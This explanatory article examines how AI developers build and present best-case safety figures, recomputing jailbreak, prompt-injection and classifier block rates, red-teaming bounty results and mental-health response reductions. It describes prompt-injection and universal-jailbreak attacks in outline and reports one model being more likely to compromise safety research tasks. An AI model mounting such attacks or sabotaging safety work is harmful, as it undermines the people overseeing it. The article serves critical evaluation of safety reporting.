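# How AI developers construct and report best-case figures in safety claims

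## Where safety figures appear and what they are made of

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta publish figures on the safety of their models, for example the share of attacks a model resists or the drop in false answers since the previous version. These figures usually support a safety claim, which is a developer's public statement that a system is safe, safer than another, or protected against some misuse or failure.

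Measuring safety involves deciding which attacks to run, what counts as a success, which earlier model to compare with and which results to put in the headline. A best-case figure is a true number that a developer gets by making those choices in its own favour. A recount of the test records would expose a false figure, such as a claim that 98% of attacks failed when the records show that 950 of 1,000 did. A best-case figure matches the records, so anyone who wants to judge it has to find out which choices produced it. The term does not imply intent. An engineer may pick a test set for good technical reasons, and a colleague writing the announcement may later pick the best row of the results.

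### Launch posts, system cards and risk reports

The same test result often appears in several forms. A launch post, the web page that announces a product, gives one or two figures for a general audience. With the model, the developer publishes a system card, which some companies call a model card, describing the model's tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI lists its cards, including those for its GPT-6 models, on a dedicated site called *Deployment safety*. Some developers also publish a separate risk report, in which they use the test results to argue for their decision to release the model. Journalists draw on all of these documents and on company statements.

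The form began with *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), which proposed a record of one or two pages to accompany each released model. Developers had released face recognition systems whose errors disproportionately affected darker-skinned women, among others, and the errors were discovered only once the systems were in use. Each card was therefore to report results for each group and explain the choice of metrics and test data. Meta used the broader term "system card" in *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022), which introduced a prototype explaining how Instagram ranks posts. Meta argued that a card for one model does not describe a whole product, because a product combines several models with other software and human staff. OpenAI's card for the image generator DALL·E 2 followed in 2022. According to the software-testing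 company Promptfoo, OpenAI began publishing cards regularly with GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic did so later.

*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) compares eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Samadi examines how developers turn test results into public judgements of safety, and finds four styles. OpenAI moved from describing risks in prose, in the GPT-4 card, to scorecards that grade each risk. Anthropic, whose card for the Claude 4 models ran to 124 pages by May 2025, argues from thresholds. It could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed a danger threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so it released the model under stronger protections. Google DeepMind spreads its case over a short model card, a longer framework report and a supplement on methods, so a reader who stops at the card sees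 little of the argument. Meta's report on the model Muse Spark presents the risk before safeguards alongside the risk that remains after them.

Samadi's main worry is that readers may remember a summary grade and forget the task, sampling and threshold behind it. OpenAI, for example, graded GPT-4o's overall risk "medium" because one category, persuasion, scored medium and the others lower. The o1 card fares better because OpenAI warned in it that further prompting or training could reveal more capability than its tests had, and that the released version might perform differently from the near-final one it tested. Outsiders rarely get the exact prompts, threshold calibration or post-release monitoring data from any of the four companies. Samadi calls this gap a structural feature of such documents and "not proof" of bad faith. Samadi compared the documents by close reading and reran no tests,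 so the comparison can show whether an outsider can follow the companies' reasoning but not whether their numbers are right.

### The eight parts of a figure

A full statement of a safety figure specifies the system tested, the event counted, the test set, the number of trials, the baseline (the system or condition the result is compared with), the grader, the result and its uncertainty. Headlines tend to include only the result and sometimes the baseline.

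The system tested may differ from the product people use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model in two configurations with different safeguards, so a result for one may not hold for the other. Anthropic itself mislabeled several charts in its *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and changed "Mythos" to "Fable" on them two days after publication. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a test for jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) run on the model without its full production safeguards. Those safeguards include classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen requests or answers and block harmful ones. Testing without the full set probably made the result worse than it would have been for the product.

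OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports a test of factual errors that clearly shows the event being counted and the test set. OpenAI counted two events, the share of individual claims that were wrong and the share of responses with at least one wrong claim. An answer with one wrong claim out of twenty has a 5% error rate by the first measure and counts as a wrong response by the second. There were three test sets: conversations with many factual claims, conversations in which users had flagged an error, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. OpenAI chose hard prompts and warned that the rates "do not reflect production prevalence". The baseline was an older model, GPT-5.5 Instant. The grader was another language model with web access, and any mistakes it made affected the results.

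The number of trials is the denominator of a rate, and it limits how precise the rate can be. The GPT-5.6 card reports uncertainty in unusual detail. To forecast how often the new model would break content rules after release, OpenAI had it rewrite the last turn of past ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI then tested whether each change from the older model was statistically significant at the 0.1 level, without correcting for the number of comparisons. At that level, up to one in ten comparisons with no real difference will look like a change, and readers can allow for this because OpenAI stated the level.

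### One test, four true claims

Suppose a developer runs the same 1,000 attacks on a model with and without a new safeguard. The safeguard reduces the number that succeed from 200 to 50, so the attack success rate (the share of attempts that succeed) falls from 20% to 5%. In one category, which makes up 100 of the 1,000 attacks, successes fall from 20 to 1. The developer can accurately report these results in several ways.

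| Claim | Calculation |
|---|---|
| "Blocks 95% of attacks" | 950 of 1,000 attacks fail with the safeguard on |
| "Cuts successful attacks by 75%" | (200 − 50) ÷ 200 |
| "Lowers the attack success rate by 15 points" | 20% − 5% |
| "Cuts successful attacks by up to 95%" | (20 − 1) ÷ 20, in the one category |

The first claim is true of the whole system, but 800 of the 1,000 attacks already failed before the safeguard was added, and the safeguard stopped a net 150 more. The 75% is a relative reduction, which is the fall in the success rate as a share of its starting value, so a drop from 4 successes to 1 would give the same figure. The 15-point reduction is also accurate, but a marketing department would presumably not choose it because it sounds modest.

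The figure in the last claim is also 95%, but it comes only from the favoured category, where successes fell from 20 to 1 in 100 attempts. Outside that category they fell from 180 to 49, a reduction of 73%. The category result is also uncertain. With one success in 100 attempts, a 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 0.03% to 5.4%, so the safeguard may work no better in this category than in the test as a whole. A fifth sentence, "one attack in twenty still succeeds", is just as true as the other four. If a developer printed the counts (200 and 50 out of 1,000, 20 and 1 out of 100), readers could work out all five.

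### From test to headline

OpenAI's prompt injection figures from the summer of 2026 are a real example of the same thing. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions meant to override the ones the model should follow. A direct injection comes from the user in the chat, while an indirect one is hidden in material the model reads through a tool, such as an email or a web page.

The GPT-5.6 card of 9 July has a table of scores on known indirect prompt injection attacks, with 1 as the best possible score. The flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 1.000 on attacks through connected apps and 0.910 on stronger attacks aimed at search and function calls. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), published six days later, describes an attacking model that OpenAI trained against defending models and whose attacks it then used to train GPT-5.6. The announcement says that Sol had "6x fewer failures" on OpenAI's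 hardest direct prompt injection benchmark than the company's best production model of four months earlier, and that Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. The sentence with the sixfold drop does not give either model's failure rate or name the older model.

Press reports left out more of the conditions. The Hacker News (2026) repeated the sixfold drop and added the older model's name, GPT-5.5, but did not say that the drop came from the hardest benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* described it as a drop in failures on direct prompt injections generally, though it also said that about 3.8% of "stronger" attacks still succeed and that this adds up over hundreds or thousands of attempts.

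On 3 August OpenAI added the GPT-Red tests to the system card and defined the rate as successful attacks divided by total queries to the defending model. The fullest press account, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), came later. It compared the 0.05% rate for direct attacks with the 3.77% rate for indirect ones, which is about 75 times as high, and pointed out that neither is the probability of a real breach. Both rates also depend on GPT-Red's abilities. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that it is weak at attacks that unfold over several exchanges and limited at attacks hidden in images. These limits don't make the 0.05% wrong, but it covers only direct attacks, and customers who use OpenAI's agents to read email have more reason to ask about the rate for indirect ones.

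The results for factual errors followed the same pattern. In the August card, OpenAI reported that Sol cut error rates by roughly 60% on all three sets of prompts. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, the new default for free users, cut them by over 60% on medical, legal and financial questions and by roughly 30% on the other two sets. OpenAI's launch post, *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), described the update to Sol as "more reliable with facts". The trade outlet CMOtech Asia reported that, on financial, medical and legal prompts, responses with an error were 68% less common with Sol and 62% less common with Luna. Luna improved most on those prompts. Its improvement was about half as large on the set OpenAI calls primary, which is drawn from ordinary fact-heavy conversations and is arguably closer to what free users ask.

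Announcements can also leave out unfavourable results. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it described the level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5, such as deception, as low and similar to that of an earlier model, and referred readers to the system card for the full assessment. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by researchers at the Norwegian institute Simula, reports that the card also included a finding by the UK's AI safety institute that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The researchers object that Anthropic reported such setbacks quietly, beneath a reassuring headline, and they found comparable ones in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5. The two statements about Mythos 5 can both be true, since an average over many behaviours may hold steady while one of them gets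 worse. Simula's summary gives the sevenfold rise without the two rates, so a reader cannot tell whether the behaviour is now common or still rare.

### Which direction is favourable, and why developers select

A favourable result is a high score on a safeguard test, which measures how many attacks are blocked or harmful requests refused, but a low score on a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model could help someone do serious harm or do it itself. Weak attacks can therefore make a safeguard look strong, while weak elicitation, meaning little effort to get the model to show its full ability, can make a dangerous model look harmless. In its August update, OpenAI avoided weak elicitation by running the capability tests at maximum reasoning effort to get an upper bound. It ran the safety tests at the lowest setting, explaining that most use happens there.

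Developers have ordinary commercial motives for selecting figures. Their rivals also publish reductions, and CMOtech Asia read the 68% figure as a sign of competitive pressure to show measurable progress. Business customers want to know that a product is safe to connect to their files. Regulators read the same documents, and a developer that looks careful has a better case against stricter rules.

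Developers also have good reasons to withhold some detail. Meta warned in 2022 that too much information in a system card could help malicious actors reverse-engineer a system, and OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal so that its attacks do not reach the public. Companies also have trade secrets to protect, and the model card that Mitchell and colleagues originally proposed did not require them to reveal proprietary training techniques. These reasons reasonably justify withholding attack prompts and training methods, but they hardly justify withholding the number of trials, the name of the baseline model or the two rates behind a "6x" figure, none of which would help an attacker or a competitor much.

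## Finding what was counted and recomputing the figure

The first check on a safety figure is to identify the event the developer counted, the denominator and the baseline, and then redo the arithmetic. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a good example because Anthropic published enough detail, including some results that count against its headline claims, for an outsider to do this.

The classifiers screen users' questions to Claude and Claude's answers, and block material that would help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To train them, Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden subjects, and had a language model generate examples of both. The first generation of classifiers appeared in February 2025 and the second in January 2026.

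### Two routes to 95%

Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which introduced the first generation of the classifiers, describes a test with 10,000 software-generated jailbreak prompts. Adding the classifiers cut the share of prompts that got a harmful answer out of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%, or from 8,600 prompts to 440.

Anthropic has drawn two different 95% figures from these numbers. In its 2025 post, it says over 95% of jailbreak attempts were refused, which is 100 − 4.4 = 95.6%. In its 2026 post on the second generation, it says the classifiers blocked 95% of the attacks that might otherwise have got past Claude's own safety training, which is (86 − 4.4) ÷ 86 = 94.9%. The first figure is a share of all 10,000 prompts, including the 1,400 that Claude refused without the classifiers, while the second is a share of only the 8,600 that worked without them. The two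 results are close only because the baseline was high. In the earlier example of 1,000 attacks, where the baseline was 20%, the same calculations gave 95% and 75%.

The size of the test set is not entirely clear. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind the post, gives the same percentages for a subset of 5,681 "held-out" prompts, which use techniques absent from the classifiers' training data. On that total, 4.4% is 250 successes rather than 440. The sampling error is well under one percentage point either way, so the discrepancy matters little here, but it could matter a lot in a smaller test.

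The definition of a successful attack needs the same attention. A language model graded the answers and counted an attack as successful if the answer covered at least a quarter of the topics found in answers from a model without safeguards, contained at least two distinct harmful topics and addressed the original question. An attack counted as blocked even if the classifier stopped the answer only after harmful material had come through. Sharma and colleagues checked 10,000 outputs and found 117 such cases. Counting them as successful attacks would add about one percentage point to the 4.4%.

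### Who wrote the attacks

Anthropic wrote the prompts itself, combining techniques from published research, its own red-teaming and automatic rewriting of text. The prompts targeted ten questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic then tested them on a "helpful-only" model, a version trained to answer everything, and discarded those that failed to get a harmful answer.

That filter is reasonable, since a prompt too garbled for any model to answer doesn't test a safeguard. But it also raises the baseline, because the 86% is now the success rate of attacks that Anthropic already knew would work on an unprotected model. Anthropic also set the classifiers' blocking thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible in its own jailbreak dataset, within fixed limits on false refusals. This may make the result look slightly better than it is.

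In a second comparison, Sharma and colleagues took a random tenth of the prompts that human red-teamers had used to attack an earlier prototype of the system. Only about 14% of these got a harmful answer from Claude without classifiers, probably because the red-teamers had changed the substance of their questions to get them through. With the prototype's classifiers on, 0.5% did. The relative reduction is (14 − 0.5) ÷ 14, or 96%.

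So the 95% holds up on prompts that Anthropic did not write, while the 86% does not. "From 86% to 4.4%" and "from 14% to 0.5%" describe filters of similar strength, but the first makes the unguarded model look far more exposed. (The 14% is easy to misread, because the paper also says that unguarded Claude *blocked* 14% of the synthetic attacks.)

### False refusals, the cost side of a block rate

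A classifier that refused every request would block 100% of attacks. Lowering the cut-off for refusal blocks more attacks but also more harmless questions, so a block rate means little without the false refusal rate at the same cut-off.

The best-known result of the first generation comes from the prototype. Before the synthetic test, Anthropic tested it with a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for the flaws they report. For a reward of up to $15,000, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months looking for a universal jailbreak that would get the model to answer ten forbidden questions, but nobody found one. In nine of the 113 reports, the model answered more than six questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. No report showed it answering more than five in full detail.

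Anthropic's central estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, and it conservatively used the bottom of that range in the headline. It was less strict about what counted as a break. One report appeared to achieve a universal jailbreak, but Sharma and colleagues did not count it because they traced it to a fault in how Anthropic had deployed the classifiers. That is fair if the question is whether the classifiers work, but a real attacker could have exploited the fault too, and Sharma and colleagues themselves recommend testing the deployment along with the classifiers.

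The prototype also refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, which would make it useless as a product. The 2025 post says that the prototype refused too many harmless queries, but only the paper gives the 44% figure. The updated system, which had the 4.4% attack success rate, raised refusals by just 0.38 percentage points, but it covered only chemical weapons. When Anthropic applied the improved method to the prototype's wider range of weapons, the false refusal rate was about 1.74%. Citing "3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak" alongside "0.38% more refusals" therefore combines the strengths of two different systems.

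The 0.38 points come from a random sample of 5,000 conversations, so they amount to about 19 extra refusals. The post says the increase was not statistically significant. With so few cases, the lack of significance means the sample was too small to measure the increase well, and is not evidence that the increase was zero.

An average over all users also hides differences between groups. Most users would never notice the classifiers, but a working chemist might run into them constantly. On a set of 1,000 everyday conversations about chemistry, the classifiers blocked 3.4% on top of the 3.6% that Claude already refused. On the chemistry questions in GPQA, a test of very hard science questions, they wrongly flagged 26%.

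### The break in the public challenge

When Anthropic published the paper, it also opened a chemical-weapons version of the system to the public for a week and challenged participants to get through eight questions. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and that another had found one that was close to universal. It added the result to the original post three days after the challenge ended and paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

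Anthropic uses 339 participants as the denominator, counting only people who passed at least one question, and mentions in a footnote that 13,960 people tried the system. One break among 13,960 people would have sounded better, so Anthropic chose the less flattering number. Neither fraction is much use here, because anyone who finds a universal jailbreak can share it with everyone else. In Anthropic's defence, participants had an automatic grader to tell them when they had succeeded, which real attackers would not have. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas it could respond to real attackers.

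Later testing found more jailbreaks against the first-generation system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the paper on the second generation, reports four that got answers to every target question on a rebuilt version of that system. The finders estimated that these took an average of 27 hours' work. The 2026 post mentions only one universal jailbreak against the first generation.

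### One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts

For the second generation, Anthropic reports one "high-risk vulnerability" in 198,000 red-teaming attempts, or 0.005 per thousand. The division is correct. The earlier attack success rate was 4.4%, or 44 per thousand, so a careless reader could wrongly conclude that the new system is nearly 9,000 times as good.

The two rates count different things. In the 4.4%, a success is a single prompt that gets a harmful answer to a single question. In the other rate, a success is a high-risk vulnerability, meaning a method of attack that answers at least six of eight questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The denominators differ even more. The 4.4% is a share of finished attacks that had already worked on an unprotected model. The other rate is a share of all 198,000 queries that human testers sent, including first drafts,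 small variations and dead ends. If a tester needs 5,000 queries to develop one high-risk attack, those queries count as one success and 4,999 failures.

Cunningham and colleagues do provide a proper comparison, because they counted the same event for four systems:

| System | Red-teaming queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
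| First generation, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Single "exchange" classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final second-generation system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

By this measure the final system is about 3.7 times as good as the first generation. Even that figure is uncertain, because it rests on a single find. At the first generation's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced about 3.7 vulnerabilities, and if finds come at random, testers would see one or none about 12% of the time even if the system had not improved. Between the first campaign and the last, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards, paying more for universal attacks and less for partial ones. The new system may well be better, since its design addresses known weaknesses of the old one, but the count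 alone is weak evidence of improvement.

The paper also contains a small error. It reports that the exchange classifier had 2.2 times fewer vulnerabilities per attempt than the first generation, but its own counts give 2.1.

The definition of a universal jailbreak matters more. The paper generally describes one as a method that works on a majority of the target questions. The single vulnerability, which worked on at least six of the eight, would arguably qualify. Anthropic's statement that no red-teamer has found a universal jailbreak depends on the stricter requirement that one method work on all eight. According to a footnote, experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, with substantial effort and automated tools, although the bounty had found none. The paper reports no such jailbreak for the final system.

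### Whether refusals fell by 87%

Anthropic also says the new system refuses 0.05% of harmless queries, "an 87% drop from the original classifiers system". The calculation is correct, since (0.38 − 0.05) ÷ 0.38 = 87%.

The comparison between 0.38% and 0.05% is weak. The 0.38% was the *increase* in refusals over an unguarded model, in a sample of conversations, for a system that covered chemical weapons. The 0.05% is the share of queries that the new classifiers flagged in a month of traffic to a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. One conversation can contain many queries, so the same classifier would tend to flag a smaller share of queries than of conversations.

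The table above gives a better baseline. The first-generation system refused 0.073% of real traffic and the final system refused 0.050%, a fall of about 32% rather than seven-eighths. Anyone reading the paper could have calculated this. The final system also refused more than either of the intermediate versions. All these rates are low (0.05% is one query in 2,000), and some of the flagged queries may have been harmful, in which case the true rate of false refusals is even lower.

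The reduction in compute also depends on the baseline. The paper's abstract reports a 40-fold reduction relative to the exchange classifier, which used the most compute of the four systems. The reduction relative to the first generation is about 29-fold, based on the paper's figures.

### From one attempt to many

An attack success rate per attempt says little about an attacker who keeps trying. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*. It fails with probability 1 − *p*, and if the attempts are independent, the chance that all *k* of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

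1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* at 4.4%, an attacker has a 36% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and an 89% chance in 50. The chance first exceeds 50% at the sixteenth attempt. A report could therefore describe the same classifier as blocking 95% of attacks or as failing nine times out of ten against someone who tries 50 times.

Real attempts are not independent, however. Suppose that 4.4% of prompts always work and the rest never do. Someone who sends one randomly chosen prompt 50 times still has a 4.4% chance of success, while someone who sends 50 different prompts has the full 89%. Some targets are also harder than others. In the prototype's bounty programme, only four reports succeeded on the hardest question, while more than 30 succeeded on the easiest. Such differences make repeated attempts less productive than the formula predicts. Learning makes them more productive, because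 a person who sees why one attempt failed can improve the next. The developer can also respond, for instance by investigating accounts that repeatedly trigger the classifiers.

Sharma and colleagues also assumed independence in a calculation that favoured the classifiers. They considered an attacker who needs the model's help with 50 steps and must get every one right. If the chance of success per step is 95% without classifiers and 77% with them, the classifiers reduce the attacker's overall chance by a factor of (0.95 ÷ 0.77)^50, or about 36,000, which the paper puts at five orders of magnitude. They call the calculation illustrative and point out that a real attacker could recover from a wrong answer by asking again. Multiplying the probabilities makes a safeguard look very strong when the attacker needs 50 successes in a row, but weak when the attacker needs one success in many tries.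 Which case is more realistic depends on the kind of harm.

### Prompt injection at 1, 10 and 100 attempts

One successful prompt injection is often enough, because it may make an agent leak a file. Anthropic publishes success rates by number of attempts, so readers can test the formula against measurements. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the results for that model, released in November 2025, on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100.

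VentureBeat reported results from the February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. With the extra safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts, so the figure for the same model can range from 0% to 78.6% depending on the setting.

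Later cards use a newer Gray Swan benchmark. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports attack success rates of 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts. The Japanese news site TechFeed reports single-attempt rates of 0.5% and 0.2%.

| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Reported rate | Rate from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
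| Opus 4.5, older benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, older benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | over 99.9% |
| Opus 4.8, newer benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
| Opus 5, newer benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

The formula overshoots every time, modestly for 10 or 15 attempts and badly for 100 or more, most likely because every attack fails in some test scenarios. The percentages for Opus 4.6 fit this explanation. 78.6% and 57.1% match 11/14 and 8/14, which suggests a test with only 14 scenarios, or a small multiple of 14, in a few of which no attack succeeded. If so, a single scenario could move the result by as much as seven points.

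The 63% for Opus 4.5 is the rate at 100 attempts on the older benchmark, while the 2.0% for Opus 5 is the rate at 15 attempts on the newer one, so the two can't be compared directly. According to TechFeed, Anthropic retired the older benchmark because its models had come close to the best possible score, which is a legitimate reason to replace it. The drop from 5.5% to 2.0% is a safer measure of improvement because both models' rates are for 15 attempts on the newer benchmark. The formula gives about 18% for Opus 5 at 100 attempts on that benchmark, but it has overestimated so far, so the real rate is probably lower.

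Few other developers publish enough for readers to do even this. VentureBeat compared documents from spring 2026 and found that Anthropic showed how prompt-injection success rises with repeated attempts, OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google published no prompt-injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

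## Reading percentage reductions and "up to" claims

The second check is to convert each percentage reduction into its starting and ending rates, and to find the spread of results behind each "up to" figure. A 65% reduction could be a fall from 20% to 7%, which means 130 fewer people per thousand get a bad answer, or from 0.2% to 0.07%, which means one or two fewer do.

A claim that OpenAI made on 27 October 2025 needs both conversions. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that an update to ChatGPT's default model had cut undesired answers in such conversations by 65-80%. The conversations covered three topics: psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms; self-harm and suicide; and emotional reliance, meaning an attachment to the chatbot that comes at the expense of a user's relationships, well-being or obligations.

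### From "65-80%" to "80%"

The range summarises one estimate per topic: 65% for psychosis and mania, 65% for self-harm and suicide, and about 80% for emotional reliance. In its news feed, OpenAI shortened this to "reducing unsafe responses by up to 80%". Digital Watch's *New ChatGPT model reduces unsafe replies by up to 80%* repeated the short version in its headline but gave the full range in the article. Two weeks later, AI Job Spot's *Redefining Responsible AI* (2025) omitted "up to" and reported "an 80% reduction in unsafe responses".

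"Up to 80%" accurately describes the best of three results, the one for emotional reliance. Someone worried about suicide needs the 65% result, which leaves more than one in three of the old failures, compared with one in five after an 80% reduction.

The event being counted also changed. In the post, OpenAI counted answers that "do not fully comply with desired behavior" under its taxonomies, detailed guides to good and bad answers on each topic. An answer could presumably fall short of such a guide by omitting a crisis line, which is a milder failure than "unsafe" suggests. OpenAI uses the two descriptions loosely. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day, reports results for what appear to be the same psychosis and emotional reliance tests as "not_unsafe", the share of answers that break no content rule.

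### Three measurements of the same update

OpenAI measured the update in three ways. It used real ChatGPT traffic to estimate the change between the version of GPT-5 released on 15 August and the one released on 3 October. It also ran both versions on more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations per topic and had AI models grade the results. Finally, psychiatrists and psychologists compared the October version with GPT-4o, an older model, on more than 1,800 answers.

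| Topic | Reduction in real traffic (estimate) | Compliance on hard tests, August to October | Reduction in failures on hard tests | Reduction found by clinicians, against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 65% | 27% to 92% | 89% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 77% to 91% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 50% to 97% | 94% | 42% |

OpenAI did not publish the reductions on the hard tests, but readers can calculate them from its compliance rates. On psychosis, failures fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89% ((73 − 8) ÷ 73). On suicide, they fell from 23% to 9%, a reduction of 61%. Compliance on the hard psychosis test rose from 27% to 92%, or 65 percentage points, which is easy to confuse with the unrelated 65% fall in failures in real traffic.

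As in the earlier example of 1,000 attacks, OpenAI could accurately describe the suicide result in several ways: compliant answers rose from 77% to 91%, an increase of 14 points or 18%, and failures fell from 23% to 9%, a drop of 61%. The same change in points is a larger percentage of a smaller starting number, so a developer whose model already does fairly well gets a bigger figure by counting failures.

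For real traffic, OpenAI gave the reductions without the starting or ending rates. Its suicide estimate also covers "additional safeguards" introduced alongside the new model, so the model alone may have reduced the rate by less than 65%.

The clinicians found smaller reductions than the automated graders did, but their baseline was GPT-4o, while the graders' was the August version of GPT-5. The gap doesn't show that the graders were too generous, because GPT-4o may have handled these conversations better than the August version did. Clinicians' ratings of the August version would have settled the question, but OpenAI did not publish any.

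The clinicians also disagreed with one another fairly often. They reached the same verdict on an answer 71-77% of the time, which OpenAI called "fair" reliability. Two raters who each called half the answers undesirable at random would agree 50% of the time, and by that benchmark the clinicians achieved 42-54% of the possible improvement over chance. If most answers were clearly good, chance agreement would be higher and the clinicians' improvement over it smaller. A model can't score much above the rate at which experts agree on what a good answer is, unless the grader applies one fixed standard, as OpenAI's automated graders do.

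### Why the hard tests give different reductions

The 89% and 61% figures both fall outside the 65% to 80% range because the hard tests and the traffic estimates cover different conversations. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warned that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". Its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) explains that most of the cases are very long conversations in which earlier turns already contain bad answers from past models. The August version's 73% failure rate therefore does not mean that ChatGPT failed nearly three-quarters of users with signs of psychosis. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* could easily have given readers that impression, because it reported the jump from 27% to 92% straight after the traffic figures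 without mentioning how OpenAI chose the cases.

An overall reduction is an average of the reductions for each kind of conversation, weighted by each kind's share of the failures before the update. Suppose extreme conversations like those in the psychosis test accounted for half of those failures in real traffic, and that failures in them fell by 89%. For the total to fall by 65%, failures in the other, more ordinary conversations must have fallen by only 41%.

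For suicide, the gap between 61% and 65% may be noise. With 1,000 conversations and independent runs, the 95% confidence interval for the 61% figure is about 51% to 69%, which includes 65%. The interval for psychosis, 86% to 91%, is far from the traffic estimate.

Hard tests are useful for showing progress, but a test set built from old models' failures may miss new weaknesses. OpenAI also used its taxonomies to train the model and to track its performance, so a high score partly shows that the model learned the taxonomies.

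OpenAI scored the August and October versions again in the November addendum, which gives a check on how stable the results are. The large gains remained, with failures falling by 93% on mental health (the card's name for the psychosis and mania test) and by 96% on emotional reliance. The results changed on the card's two self-harm tests. On the test for conversations in which users express an intent to harm themselves, the two versions scored 0.874 and 0.933 in October, a 47% fall in failures, but both scored 0.893 in November. On the test for requests for instructions, the reduction grew from 44% to 60%. OpenAI did not explain these shifts. The developer Simon Willison complained that the card has "vanishingly little detail" about what the tests contain.

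### Failures that remain at ChatGPT's scale

OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* calculated that these are about 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people, based on 800 million weekly users. The groups overlap, so the numbers shouldn't be added together.

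The number of users with signs of suicidal intent who still get an undesired answer depends on the starting rate, which OpenAI left out. If 10% of these 1.2 million users received one in a given week before the update, that was 120,000 people, and a 65% reduction leaves 42,000. If the starting rate was 1%, the reduction leaves 4,200. A reader who assumed an 80% reduction would expect 24,000 or 2,400. The 9% failure rate from the hard test would give 108,000, but that rate is probably far too high for ordinary conversations.

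These are counts of people, whereas OpenAI's reductions apply to answers. Someone who talks to ChatGPT for hours is more likely to get at least one undesired answer, though many undesired answers do no harm.

The prevalence estimates are also uncertain. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages, or one in 10,000, showed signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that caught every such message and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the rest would flag ten ordinary messages for each real one. OpenAI acknowledged this problem in a footnote and warned that its estimates might change materially. It gave no margin of error for the 65-80% either. Those figures are the range across three topics, though they are easy to mistake for a margin of error. In the November addendum, OpenAI said that live tests of the next model had "wide error bars" because bad answers were so rare and the tests fairly small. The October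 estimates may rest on more data.

### Calls for better evidence, and OpenAI's later figures

According to Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis*, Steven Adler, who led safety projects at OpenAI until late 2024, responded to the October post in the *New York Times* the next day. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the company had "mitigated" ChatGPT's mental health problems and would allow erotic content for verified adults. In his essay, which DT Next ran in condensed form as *Moral hazard*, Adler asked OpenAI to prove that it had mitigated the problems. He called for regular reports on mental health risks, perhaps quarterly, like those YouTube, Meta and Reddit publish on other safety matters. He also objected that OpenAI had left out the historical comparisons that would show whether things had improved.

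OpenAI compared ChatGPT's answers in August and October, but it gave only a single snapshot of how many users were in distress, so readers could not tell whether the number was rising. Georgetown Law (2025) said that OpenAI had neither described in detail how it identified problematic exchanges nor committed to regular updates. OpenAI had warned that future measurements might not be comparable with past ones.

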